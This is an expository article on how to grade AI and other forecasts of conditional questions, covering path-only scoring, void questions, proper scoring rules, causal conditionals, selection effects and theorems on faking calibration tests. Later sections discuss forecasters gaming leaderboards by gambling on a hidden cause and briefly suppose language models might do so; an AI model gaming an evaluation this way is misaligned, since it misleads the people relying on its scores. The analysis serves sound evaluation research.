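# Should AI forecasts be graded only on events that happened?

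## What it means to grade a forecast about a branch that never happened

Researchers and companies now use large language models to estimate the probability of events, such as a ceasefire holding or a firm going bankrupt. Evaluators usually wait to see what happens, then compare the model's probabilities with the outcomes. This is harder for conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first.

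Suppose a state legislature is about to vote on a bill to subsidise home insulation. An analyst asks an AI model how likely household energy use is to fall next year if the bill passes, and how likely if it fails. The model answers 80% and 20%. Then the bill fails. The evaluator can check the 20% against next year's energy figures, but no figures will ever exist for a year in which the bill had passed. Evaluators usually leave the 80% ungraded. Whether this is good enough matters more as such forecasts become routine. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to one company's forecasting tool, describes output that always has one column for the world where the condition holds and another for the world where it doesn't.

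### Terms and scores

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a forecasting query as specifying the target, the date or rule that will settle it, and the form of the answer, with the target revealed only after the forecaster has answered. A branch is one way events could go from a given point, such as a bill passing or failing. The realized path is the sequence of branches that occurs. A conditional forecast, written P(B|A), is a probability for B given that A holds, and a full conditional forecast gives probabilities at every branch.

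Conditional questions don't fit the survey's formulation in one respect, because the target may never be observed. The forecasting platform Metaculus scores only the forecasts whose condition occurred. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion, first if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market and then if it did not. Forecasters put the chances at 56% and 44%. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores only the forecasts behind the 44%. The other half of the pair becomes a void question, which the organisers cancel because its condition did not occur. Here, path-only scoring means any grading that uses only the forecasts made along the realized path and the outcomes observed there.

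Counting right and wrong answers discards most of the information in a forecast. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that models that put 0.55 and 0.95 on the same event make the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence. The two standard scores keep that information. Let f be the forecast, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Brier score = (f − y)²

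Log score = ln f if y = 1, and ln(1 − f) if y = 0

Lower Brier scores and higher log scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.95 gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and a forecast of 0.55 gets 0.2025. If it doesn't, they get 0.9025 and 0.3025. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, giving the same two forecasts about −3.0 and −0.8 when the event doesn't happen.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true belief. For the Brier score, if the event has probability p, the expected score of a forecast f is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (p − f)² + p(1 − p). *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this algebra to separate error, (p − f)², from noise, p(1 − p). The noise does not depend on f, and the error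 is zero only when f equals p.

### What the error costs

Write A for the bill passing and B for energy use falling. The model's full conditional forecast is P(A) = 0.1, P(B|A) = 0.8 and P(B|not A) = 0.2. Suppose it is right about everything except what follows passage, where the true probability is 0.3. (Not everyone accepts that a single vote has "true" probabilities; take them here as a stipulation.)

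| Path | Model's probability | True probability | Forecast of B that gets a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill passes, energy use falls | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| Bill passes, energy use doesn't fall | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Bill fails, energy use falls | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| Bill fails, energy use doesn't fall | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.2 |

The bill fails nine times in ten. When it does, the evaluator gives the model 0.01 for its forecast of the vote and either 0.04 or 0.64 for its forecast of energy use, depending on the energy figures. A rival model that had P(B|A) = 0.3 or 0.99, and agreed on everything else, would get the same scores, so the error in P(B|A) goes unpenalized.

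If the bill passes, the error makes the score worse on average. The forecast of 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46, while the correct forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The gap is 0.25, which equals (0.3 − 0.8)². But any single case can mislead, because energy use falls three times in ten, and the wrong forecast then scores better than the correct one, with 0.04 against 0.49.

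Before the vote, the expected penalty for the error is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or about 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.058 with the log score. That is small, but it still gives a forecaster who believes 0.3 and thinks the bill might pass a reason to report 0.3. The evaluator is in a worse position, because with ten independent questions like this one, there is about a 35% chance that the condition never comes true.

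Dropping the condition and asking only about B would make the mistake even harder to detect. The model's overall probability for B is 0.26 and the true one is 0.21, so the expected penalty for the error shrinks to 0.05², or 0.0025. Forecasters can also agree on P(A) and P(B) but disagree about how the events are connected, which is one reason Metaculus gives for asking conditional questions. For example, a forecaster who shares this model's P(A) but thinks the bill is irrelevant, and so puts B at 0.26 in both branches, also matches the model on P(B).

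### Learning, intervening and looking back

The 0.3 in this example is the right probability for someone who learns that the bill has passed. The effect of passing the bill is a different question, and so is what would have happened had the vote gone the other way. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives each of the three its own notation. P(y|x) is the probability of y on observing x. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y if someone steps in and makes x happen. P(yₓ|x′, y′) is the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ occurred instead.

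The insulation bill example can give a different number for each. Suppose the bill has no effect on energy use, but high energy prices lead households to cut back and also make legislators keener on insulation. Let the chance of a fall in energy use be 0.35 when prices are high and 0.15 when they are low. Let prices be high in 75% of the cases where the bill passes and 25% of those where it fails. Then P(B|A) = 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.30, and the same calculation for failure gives 0.20, as in the tree.

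Now suppose a lobbyist decides the vote. Forcing the bill to pass or fail doesn't change prices, which are high with probability 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30 in both cases. So P(B|do(A)) = 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.21, and forcing the bill to fail also gives 0.21. News that the bill had passed should raise anyone's estimate of B from 0.21 to 0.30, but forcing it to pass doesn't make B more likely.

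Finally, suppose the bill has failed and energy use has not fallen. Would it have fallen had the bill passed? If the bill never makes any difference, the probability is 0. But if the bill would have helped in some circumstances and backfired in equally many, so that energy use after passage is a fresh draw at the odds set by prices, the probability is about 0.19. Every experiment would give 0.21 in both cases, so experiments alone can't settle the question. Pearl's example is a drug trial, where nobody can go back and rerun the trial on the treated patients without the drug. More generally, *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) states the standard result that a model that can answer backward-looking questions can also answer questions about intervening and observing, but a model that can answer those can't always answer the backward-looking ones.

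English verbs mark part of the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Anyone who knows that Kennedy was assassinated should accept the first sentence but can consistently reject the second. The contrast goes back to the philosopher Ernest Adams, though his own pair was about whether Kennedy would be alive, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Counterfactuals*. The notes also record that Adams called such sentences justified or unjustified because he denied that conditionals are true or false. On that view, a conditional forecast can be reasonable or unreasonable, but there is no true conditional statement for it to match.

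Forecasters who confuse these questions can do harm. In child-welfare call screening, workers want to know a child's risk of another referral if they screen the call out. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) explains that past records mix children whose calls workers screened out with children whose calls they screened in. A model fitted to all of them estimates the risk under whatever decisions past workers made, and may rate a child as safe because workers usually intervened. FutureSearch offers a separate function for conditions that the user controls, such as the choice of a vendor, which it treats as a causal question. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asks language models the backward-looking question of whether an outcome would have gone up, gone down or stayed much the same without a policy that a country adopted.

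### Possible conditions and impossible ones

Scoring has limits even when the question is only what to expect on learning A. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it gives the right probabilities for every condition that has a positive chance of occurring, and counterfactually correct if it does so for conditions that have no chance of occurring. They draw the distinction mainly for forecasts that influence the events they describe, and give a simpler version for forecasts that don't.

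An error is counterfactual here only if the condition could not have occurred, whereas in ordinary speech the word covers anything that didn't happen. The bill in the example failed, but it had a 10% chance of passing, so the model's 0.8 is an observational error. If the legislature had already adjourned for good, with no chance of a vote, the same 0.8 would be a counterfactual error.

Boeken and colleagues prove, for the simpler case, that if an evaluator applies a strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the true belief earns the best expected score) to whichever condition comes true, only observationally correct forecasts achieve the best expected score. As in the arithmetic above, the forecaster can report anything about impossible conditions without penalty. The proof distinguishes sharply between possible and impossible conditions, but the incentive to forecast accurately fades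 gradually as a condition becomes less likely. The expected penalty for the model's error is 0.025 when the bill has a 10% chance, 0.00025 when it has a 0.1% chance, and zero when it has no chance. With any realistic set of scores, an evaluator may find it hard to distinguish a very unlikely branch from an impossible one.

### Two views of what a grade is for

On one view, only outcomes can test a forecast. The statistician Philip Dawid's prequential principle assesses forecasters only on their forecasts along the realized path. Explaining the attitude behind it to Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he said statisticians should "make statements which we can actually be tested on". He also denies that nature has probabilities and recognizes only data and people's models of the data. If he is right, the 0.3 in the tree was not a fact that anyone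 could have discovered. An evaluator who marks down the 0.8 after the bill has failed is comparing it with another forecast, probably the evaluator's own, and the grade measures agreement between the two. Path-only scoring avoids this. It also gives forecasters some reason to take care over every branch they think possible, since they don't know in advance which one will be scored.

The argument for the opposing position is that someone using forecasts to choose between options has to compare what would follow from each. Dawid (2020) also makes this argument in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, using the example of a person with a headache deciding whether to take aspirin. The person needs one probability distribution for how long the headache will last with the aspirin and another for how long it will last without it. Those two distributions are enough to make the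 decision, whatever the person's losses, but one alone is not.

A legislator who treats the model's two numbers in this way will think that passing the bill raises the chance of lower energy use by 60 percentage points. The true conditional probabilities differ by 10 points, and the bill's effect may be zero. Yet if the bill fails, the model's grade is as good as a perfect forecaster's. Path-only scoring also weights each error by how likely its branch was, and users may care most about an unlikely branch. One of the first pairs that Metaculus proposed, for example, was conditional on a US debt default.

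Dawid can hold both views because he looks for the missing evidence in other cases. He would estimate the two aspirin distributions by giving the pills to one large group of similar people with similar headaches and withholding them from another, so that other patients supply evidence about the branch this patient didn't take. He sees much less value in asking what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment, which he thinks is irrelevant to treating the next one. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) replies that even some of those questions have testable answers, and gives a procedure for telling which ones experiments can settle once a researcher has specified how the variables cause one another. In linear systems, experiments can settle all of them. But someone still has to defend the causal assumptions, and an insulation bill that comes up only once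 provides far less evidence for them than a thousand headaches do.

The disagreement is largely about whether evidence that depends on such assumptions should count towards a grade. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), the researchers could not observe epidemics under policies that governments did not adopt. They tested their model at 13 dates by giving it the policies that governments later adopted and withholding later hospital admissions. They also used it to project six scenarios from each branch point, five of which departed from what governments did. Trusting those five projections means relying on the model's record with the actual policies and assuming that its accuracy carries over from one branch to another. Accuracy doesn't carry over in the insulation forecast, where the 0.2 was exactly right but the 0.8 was off by half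 the scale.

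## The case for grading only what happened

Dawid's view that only outcomes can test a forecast has a formal version. *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) set out the prequential approach to statistics, a name that joins "predictive" to "sequential". A forecaster gives a probability for the next event, learns what happened, gives a probability for the event after that, and so on. The prequential principle is that the grade should depend only on the forecasts and the outcomes. Dawid's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, rule out asking how a forecasting system "might have behaved for other sequences".

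*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster in Chicago who made 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976. The stated probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. Anyone can check this from the record without knowing how the forecaster arrived at the numbers.

### The weak and strong principles

Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, call this the weak prequential principle, to distinguish it from a stronger one. One reason for it is that a forecaster may not have decided what to forecast in histories that didn't occur. Someone who gives a chance of rain each morning needn't have decided on Monday what to say on Friday if Thursday turns out dry. Vovk (2023), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, calculates that a complete plan for 30 days of rain or no rain would require 2³⁰ − 1 independent numbers, more than a billion.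 Even that plan would leave out the data that a real forecaster receives overnight from weather stations around the world.

Asking forecasters afterwards what they would have predicted after a different history doesn't help much. Vovk and Shen explain in *Prequential Randomness* that finding out would mean changing Thursday's weather, letting the rest of the world respond, and then asking for Friday's forecast. They call this approach philosophically questionable.

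This reason is weaker for an AI model, because an evaluator can ask it about every branch in advance. The model in the insulation example did output 0.8. But the principle also has a basis that applies to any forecaster, which is that only forecasts along the realized path can be checked against data.

A forecaster who made no mistakes can also fail if the grade depends on events that didn't happen. Dawid and Vovk consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before the first toss, the right probability of heads is 50% for every toss, which is an average over all the ways the tosses could go. Suppose the coin then lands heads 90% of the time. An evaluator who compares that 90% with the initial 50% will reject the forecaster. But the forecaster updates the probability after each toss, so the forecasts move towards 90%, and an evaluator who compares the results with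 these updated forecasts will pass the forecaster.

The strong principle concerns what the evaluator may conclude from a grade. To call a grade bad, the evaluator has to know what grades a correct forecaster would tend to get. A statistic satisfies the strong principle if the distribution of a correct forecaster's grades is the same, at least over long sequences, whatever the true probabilities are. One example is the number of events that happened minus the sum of their forecast probabilities, divided by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p). If the forecasts are correct and enough of the events are uncertain, this statistic approximately follows the standard bell curve. A value of 4 is therefore suspicious for any forecaster, and the evaluator can calculate it from the forecasts and outcomes alone.

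Other statistics fail this requirement. In one of Dawid and Vovk's examples, two people forecast a series of measurements. The first expects each value to be about half the one before, and the second always expects values around 2. Every measurement turns out to be 4, so the two issue identical forecasts throughout. An evaluator then calculates how likely such a high final value was, as judged at the start. The probability is 0.00027 for the first forecaster and 0.023 for the second. These differ only because the two would have made different forecasts if the earlier measurements had been different.

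### Adding scores along the path

The main mathematical argument for path-only scoring is that it gives forecasters a reason to be accurate at every branch that events might reach. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the outcomes and p the forecaster's probabilities. By the chain rule of probability,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂|x₁) × … × p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂|x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

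The log score for the whole history equals the sum of the log scores of the forecasts issued along the way. If the insulation bill fails and energy use doesn't fall, the model scores ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or about −0.11 − 0.22 = −0.33. That is also the log of 0.72, the probability it gave to that path.

Now let q be the true probabilities. The forecaster's shortfall on a given history is ln q − ln p, and the chain rule splits it into one term for each forecast. A forecast at a particular branch point contributes only in histories that pass through that point. Averaging over all the histories therefore gives

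Expected penalty = Σ q(v) × D(qᵥ‖pᵥ)

where v runs over the branch points and q(v) is the true probability of reaching v. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log score lost at v by forecasting pᵥ when the truth is qᵥ. For a yes-or-no event it is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), and it is zero only if the forecast is right.

The insulation example has three branch points. The model is right about the vote and about what follows failure, so those two add nothing to the expected penalty. Its forecast of what follows passage adds 0.1 × 0.58, the 0.058 penalty from the earlier example. Every mistake adds to the expected penalty, provided events have some chance of reaching it. This isn't limited to the logarithmic score. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (2021) proves that adding up any strictly proper score along the path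 gives a strictly proper score for the forecaster's whole distribution over histories.

Applying such a score doesn't require knowing q. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains AI agents to forecast events, relies on this, since the reported probabilities and the eventual outcome are enough to grade and train a model.

Betting shows roughly how long the evidence takes to build up. Dawid and Vovk imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets at the forecaster's odds without ever going into debt. If the gambler bets using a rival set of probabilities, each outcome multiplies the capital by the rival's probability for it divided by the forecaster's. The logarithm of the capital is the gap between the two log scores. A gambler who knows that the right probability after passage is 0.3 will typically multiply the capital by about 1.8 each time a bill passes, and keep the same amount when one fails. If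 each bill has a 10% chance of passing, it would take around 50 similar bills to turn £1 into £20.

Grading forecasts only on what happened becomes very demanding over a long enough series. Dawid describes a test that checks calibration on every subset of trials that a computer program could select using earlier outcomes and forecasts. If two sets of computable forecasts both pass this test on the same outcomes, they must converge. A long history of outcomes therefore nearly determines what the right forecasts were.

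Grading only what happened doesn't fix the forecasts at branch points that history didn't reach. Ten yes-or-no events in a row have 1,023 branch points, and any one history passes through only ten. With 20 events there are more than a million, and a history passes through 20. Before the first event, each reachable point carries some weight in the expected penalty. After the last event, the points on the path have a weight of one and all the others zero.

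Vovk and Shen prove that a record survives every computable betting strategy exactly when the missing forecasts can be filled in some way that makes the outcomes look typical. Grading only what happened therefore gives the forecaster the benefit of the doubt about situations that never arose. That is reasonable for judging the forecasts that were tested, but someone who wanted to rely on the 0.8 learns nothing from it.

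### Why void questions keep forecasters honest

It may seem that cancelling a question removes the reason to answer it carefully. Suppose a forecaster reports f for the chance of B given A. If A occurs, the evaluator applies a proper score S. If not, the evaluator cancels the question and awards some constant c, such as zero. Then

Expected score = P(A) × E[S(f, B) | A] + (1 − P(A)) × c

The report f appears only in the first term, and P(A) just scales that term. So the report that would be best if A were certain is also best when A is merely possible, and for a proper score that report is P(B|A). In the insulation example, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.3 still carries the expected Brier penalty of 0.025, whatever c is.

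The argument assumes that the forecast can't affect the condition. If publishing a high number would help the bill pass, then P(A) also depends on f, and the forecaster may gain by reporting a number that differs from its actual estimate.

Void questions also elicit only one kind of conditional probability. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0.30, the correct probability on learning that the bill has passed, rather than 0.21, the correct probability if a lobbyist forces it through. Reporting 0.21 adds an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.09², or about 0.0008. Even honest answers can therefore mislead someone deciding whether to pass the bill.

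### A rule that reads all the numbers

An evaluator who objects that the 0.8 never enters the score might look for a rule that uses every number in the forecast. The log score doesn't, because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what occurred. If the bill fails and energy use doesn't fall, the model gets ln 0.72 regardless of the probabilities it gave for what would follow passage.

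The quadratic score does depend on the other probabilities. For the four paths in the insulation example, it is the sum of (probability − outcome)² over all four, where the outcome is 1 for the path that occurred and 0 for the rest. Call the model's forecast of B after passage r. Its probabilities for the two paths through passage are 0.1r and 0.1(1 − r). If the bill fails, both outcomes are 0, and the two paths add

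0.01 × [r² + (1 − r)²]

to the score. For r = 0.8 this comes to 0.0068, and for the correct r = 0.3 it comes to 0.0058. Lower is better, so the rule seems to have caught the mistake. But r = 0.5 does better still, at 0.0050. The formula doesn't contain the true probability at all. If the truth had been 0.8, a forecaster who said so would have got the same 0.0068 and lost to one who said 0.3.

The quadratic score is still proper. To help explain why, the next table gives the expected score over all four paths for several values of r when the truth is 0.3.

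| Forecast of B after passage (r) | Expected score if the bill fails | Expected score if the bill passes | Expected score before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3368 | 1.4208 | 0.4452 |
| 0.3 | 0.3326 | 1.4406 | 0.4434 |
| 0.5 | 0.3318 | 1.4558 | 0.4442 |
| 0.8 | 0.3336 | 1.4816 | 0.4484 |

If the bill fails, the best report is 0.5. If it passes, the best report is 0, because the rule then rewards the forecaster for putting as much probability as possible on the likelier of the two remaining paths. A report of 0.3 is best only on average over both outcomes, weighted by the chance of each, so the rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest if they don't yet know the result of the vote. Once the vote is over, the part of the grade that comes from the untaken branch rewards hedging. The incentive to be honest is also weaker than with a void question. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.3 worsens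 the average score by 0.005, compared with 0.025 for a void question.

If a bill fails, no scoring rule that uses only the forecasts and the observed data can favour the forecaster who was right about what would have followed its passage. Suppose two worlds are identical except that the probability of some outcome, if the bill passes, is 0.3 in one and 0.8 in the other. When the bill fails, the evaluator sees the same kinds of data with the same probabilities in both worlds, so a forecaster's expected grade is also the same in both. An evaluator who wants to grade a forecast of 0.8 needs other evidence, such as what happened after similar bills passed.

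### Choosing which forecasts to grade

Cancelling a question means grading only some forecasts, and whether this is safe depends on how the evaluator chooses them. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when people look only at forecasts of events that turned out to be extreme. It mentions the seismologists whom an Italian court convicted after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people. (Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.) If evaluators check forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy.

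A simulation of 10,000 cases shows that grading forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster. One forecaster knows everything that anyone could know about each quantity and reports it correctly. Another, the "extremist", has the same knowledge but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is two and a half times the standard deviation of the quantity. Over all the cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist has the lower error, at 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecaster. The same reversal happens with proper scores for full probability distributions. It disappears when the quantities are predictable enough, but few people need a forecaster for such quantities.

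The cause is that selecting by outcome changes which report is best. Lerch and colleagues give the general formula, in which the best report is no longer the true distribution but that distribution multiplied by the evaluator's weights and rescaled. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, if the evaluator keeps a share a of the cases where the event happened and a share b of those where it didn't, the best report is

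ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

An evaluator can select for events that happened without meaning to. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that questions written from news articles lean towards things that happened, because newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen. Suppose a question set includes every event that happened and a tenth of those that didn't. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance then scores best on average by reporting 0.3/(0.3 + 0.07), or 81%. On such a set, the insulation model's mistaken 0.8 would score better than the correct 0.3.

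Void questions avoid this problem because the evaluator selects cases by A and grades the forecast of B. The forecaster knew the condition in advance and gave a probability that takes it into account. Dawid's calibration tests allow the same kind of selection. For instance, a test can include only days that follow two rainy days in a row and have a forecast below 50%. The problem returns if the evaluator selects by a condition that the question didn't include. An evaluator who asks for the overall chance that energy use will fall, but grades the answer only if the bill passes, rewards a report of 0.30 when the honest answer is 0.21.

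People who care most about extreme events can still emphasise them without distorting the incentives. Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that keep every case but record less detail about the ordinary ones. One such score evaluates the forecast in detail when the outcome is extreme, and otherwise uses only the probability the forecaster gave to a non-extreme outcome. Under this score, where lower is better, the perfect forecaster gets 0.164 and the other forecaster gets 2.205.

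### Events that have not happened yet

Evaluators face a related choice when some outcomes are not yet known. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) consider forecasts of when something will happen, such as a flood or a machine failure. In one simulation, five forecasters predict how long each of 10,000 products will last. "HighInfoHannah" has the most information and uses it correctly. "PessimisticPenny" has the same information but predicts failures too early.

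After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. An evaluator who grades only those puts Penny ahead of Hannah, by 0.237 to 0.315 on a score where lower is better. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, since the evaluator has selected the products that failed early. The evaluator can fix this by keeping the surviving products and grading the probability that each forecaster gave to survival. Under the log score, if a product fails at time t before the cutoff, the forecaster receives the log of the probability density they put on t. If it is still working at the cutoff, they receive the log of the probability they gave to it lasting that long. When Taggart and colleagues do this with a six-month cutoff, Hannah comes first.

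The paper shows that evaluators can also grade forecasts of the median waiting time before all the results are in, but it proves that no comparable method exists for the mean, because the mean depends on how long the last remaining cases will take, which nobody has observed yet.

Provisional scores like these could greatly shorten the wait to grade long-range forecasts. A forecaster who gives a technology a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 can be graded before it arrives. But these scores work because "not yet" is itself an observation of what happened. The energy figures for a hypothetical year in which the bill had passed will never be available, whatever the cutoff date.

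### One hidden cause behind many questions

Under a proper score, honest forecasting does best on average, but a contest or leaderboard rewards whoever comes first. The honest forecast may not be the one most likely to win when a single history decides many questions. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. Someone secretly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a long series of later tosses comes up heads two-thirds of the time, and if it lands tails, one-third of the time. Three forecasters predict the series before it begins. One always gives heads a probability of 2/3, one always gives it 1/3, and the honest one gives it 1/2, which is the right probability for each toss given what they know.

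| Forecast for every toss | Log score per toss if the hidden coin is heads | Log score per toss if it is tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Higher scores are better, so the honest forecaster's average of −0.69 over the two cases beats the gamblers' average of about −0.75. Over a long series, though, one of the gamblers will almost certainly come first. Even a thousand tosses don't help, because they all depend on the same hidden coin, and the evaluator sees only one toss of that coin.

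In September 2024, a forecaster answering questions about American politics in 2025 would have found that many of the answers depended on who won the presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, while a gambler picks one and answers every question as if that candidate will win. It is unclear whether current language models gamble in this way. Even without deliberate gambling, developers who test many models with different biases and keep the best scorer will tend to pick one that was overconfident in a lucky direction.

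Letting forecasters update after each toss removes most of the gambler's advantage. A forecaster who starts with even odds on the hidden coin will soon work out which way it landed. This forecaster's probability for the whole series is the average of the two gamblers' probabilities, so it is at least half the winner's. By the chain rule, the forecaster's total log score is therefore never more than ln 2, or about 0.69, below the winner's, however long the series. The forecaster who sticks to 1/2 falls about 5.7 behind over 100 tosses. Many AI benchmarks collect all their forecasts at once, so forecasters can't learn from earlier outcomes in this way. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own forecasting date, so that no single election affects every period.

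Conditional questions can also solve this problem. Suppose the evaluator asks for the chance of heads on each toss if the hidden coin landed heads, and again if it landed tails, then cancels the set that doesn't apply. The honest answers are 2/3 and 1/3. The honest forecaster gets −0.64 per toss whichever way the hidden coin landed, the same as the lucky gambler. But the evaluator has to name the hidden cause in advance. That is easy for a scheduled election, but few people writing questions in early 2019 would have thought to make them conditional on a pandemic.

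## How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test of realized forecasts

Besides ranking forecasters, an evaluator may want to know whether a forecaster has any real knowledge. A common check is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days it gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability it uses. But if it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated without having noticed the pattern.

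Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use this example to split the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

An evaluator calculates the calibration and refinement scores by grouping days with the same forecast. Lower is better for both scores. The calibration score is the average squared gap between a group's forecast and how often it rained in that group. The refinement score is the average variance of the weather within the groups, so it is low when the forecaster has put similar days together.

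| Forecast before wet days / dry days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 75% and 25% is poorly calibrated but has spotted the pattern, and anyone with the records can correct the numbers. A series of 50% forecasts can't be corrected this way because it contains no information about the pattern.

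A calibration test also doesn't ensure that informed forecasters share all they know. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study experts who know the true probabilities and want to influence a decision-maker. These experts can pass the test with forecasts that are right on average but less informative than the truth. For example, a forecaster who knows that it rains every second day can pass by giving a 50% chance of rain every day.

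### A game against the weather

A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated only if it rains half the time. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about what produces them.

The forecaster has to randomize. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) describes an opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 30% and 60%, and the opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the result, the opponent can no longer guarantee an error that large.

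Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker". The proof starts with a forecaster who knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance. Each day, the forecaster works out the probability of rain given everything that has happened so far, rounds it and announces it. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of rain over many days comes close to the forecasts, so they are calibrated.

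So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, in a game where each player can randomize among finitely many options, if every strategy of the opponent has a reply that secures a certain result, then one randomized strategy secures that result against all of them. In matching pennies, for example, a player who knows how often the opponent shows heads can match at least half the time, and a player who knows nothing can do the same by tossing a fair coin. Likewise, the forecaster can do well by randomizing, without knowing the rainmaker's strategy.

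Hart shows that N³ days are enough to bring the expected average gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/N. That means 1,000 days for a gap of 10 percentage points and a million for one point. Several journals rejected the original result on the grounds that it "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear in print.

The minimax proof shows only that a strategy exists, but some procedures for doing this are simple. Suppose it has rained too often on days labelled 40% and too rarely on days labelled 50%. The forecaster chooses at random between those two labels, with odds that depend on how far off each label's record is. Rain makes the 40% record worse and the 50% record better, while a dry day does the reverse. On average the two effects nearly cancel, so neither record can drift far from its label. The forecaster needs to know past forecasts and outcomes, but nothing about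 meteorology.

### From calibration to other tests

Evaluators can make calibration harder to fake by checking it on selected days. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, consider weather that repeats two dry days and two wet days forever. A constant forecast of 50% passes on all days together, on odd days and on even days. It fails on the days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then. But adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a randomizing forecaster can pass every check on an infinite list at once, including all those a computer program could carry out. Dawid showed that two sets of forecasts must converge if both pass all such checks, but this result applies only to computable forecasts, so it doesn't cover a forecaster who randomizes.

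The general theorems cover any test, not just calibration. They usually feature a tester, Alice, and a self-proclaimed expert, Bob. Bob announces a theory P for an endless series of yes-or-no events, which gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. A test T takes the theory and the realized history s, and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

Alice doesn't want to reject a correct expert, so she requires that for every theory P

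P({s : T(s, P) = 1}) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.05. In other words, if Bob's theory is true, he passes with a probability of at least 95%. A test is manipulable if Bob has some way ζ of picking theories at random such that for every history s

ζ({P : T(s, P) = 1}) ≥ 1 − ε

Here the 95% comes entirely from Bob's own randomizing, so he will probably pass whatever happens in the world. A prequential test gives the same result for any two theories whose forecasts agree along the realized path.

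In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved that every prequential test is manipulable if it ends by a fixed date and rarely rejects a correct theory. His proof uses the same kind of game. If Bob knew which random process nature uses, he could pass by announcing it. The minimax theorem then implies that he has a single randomized strategy that works against every process.

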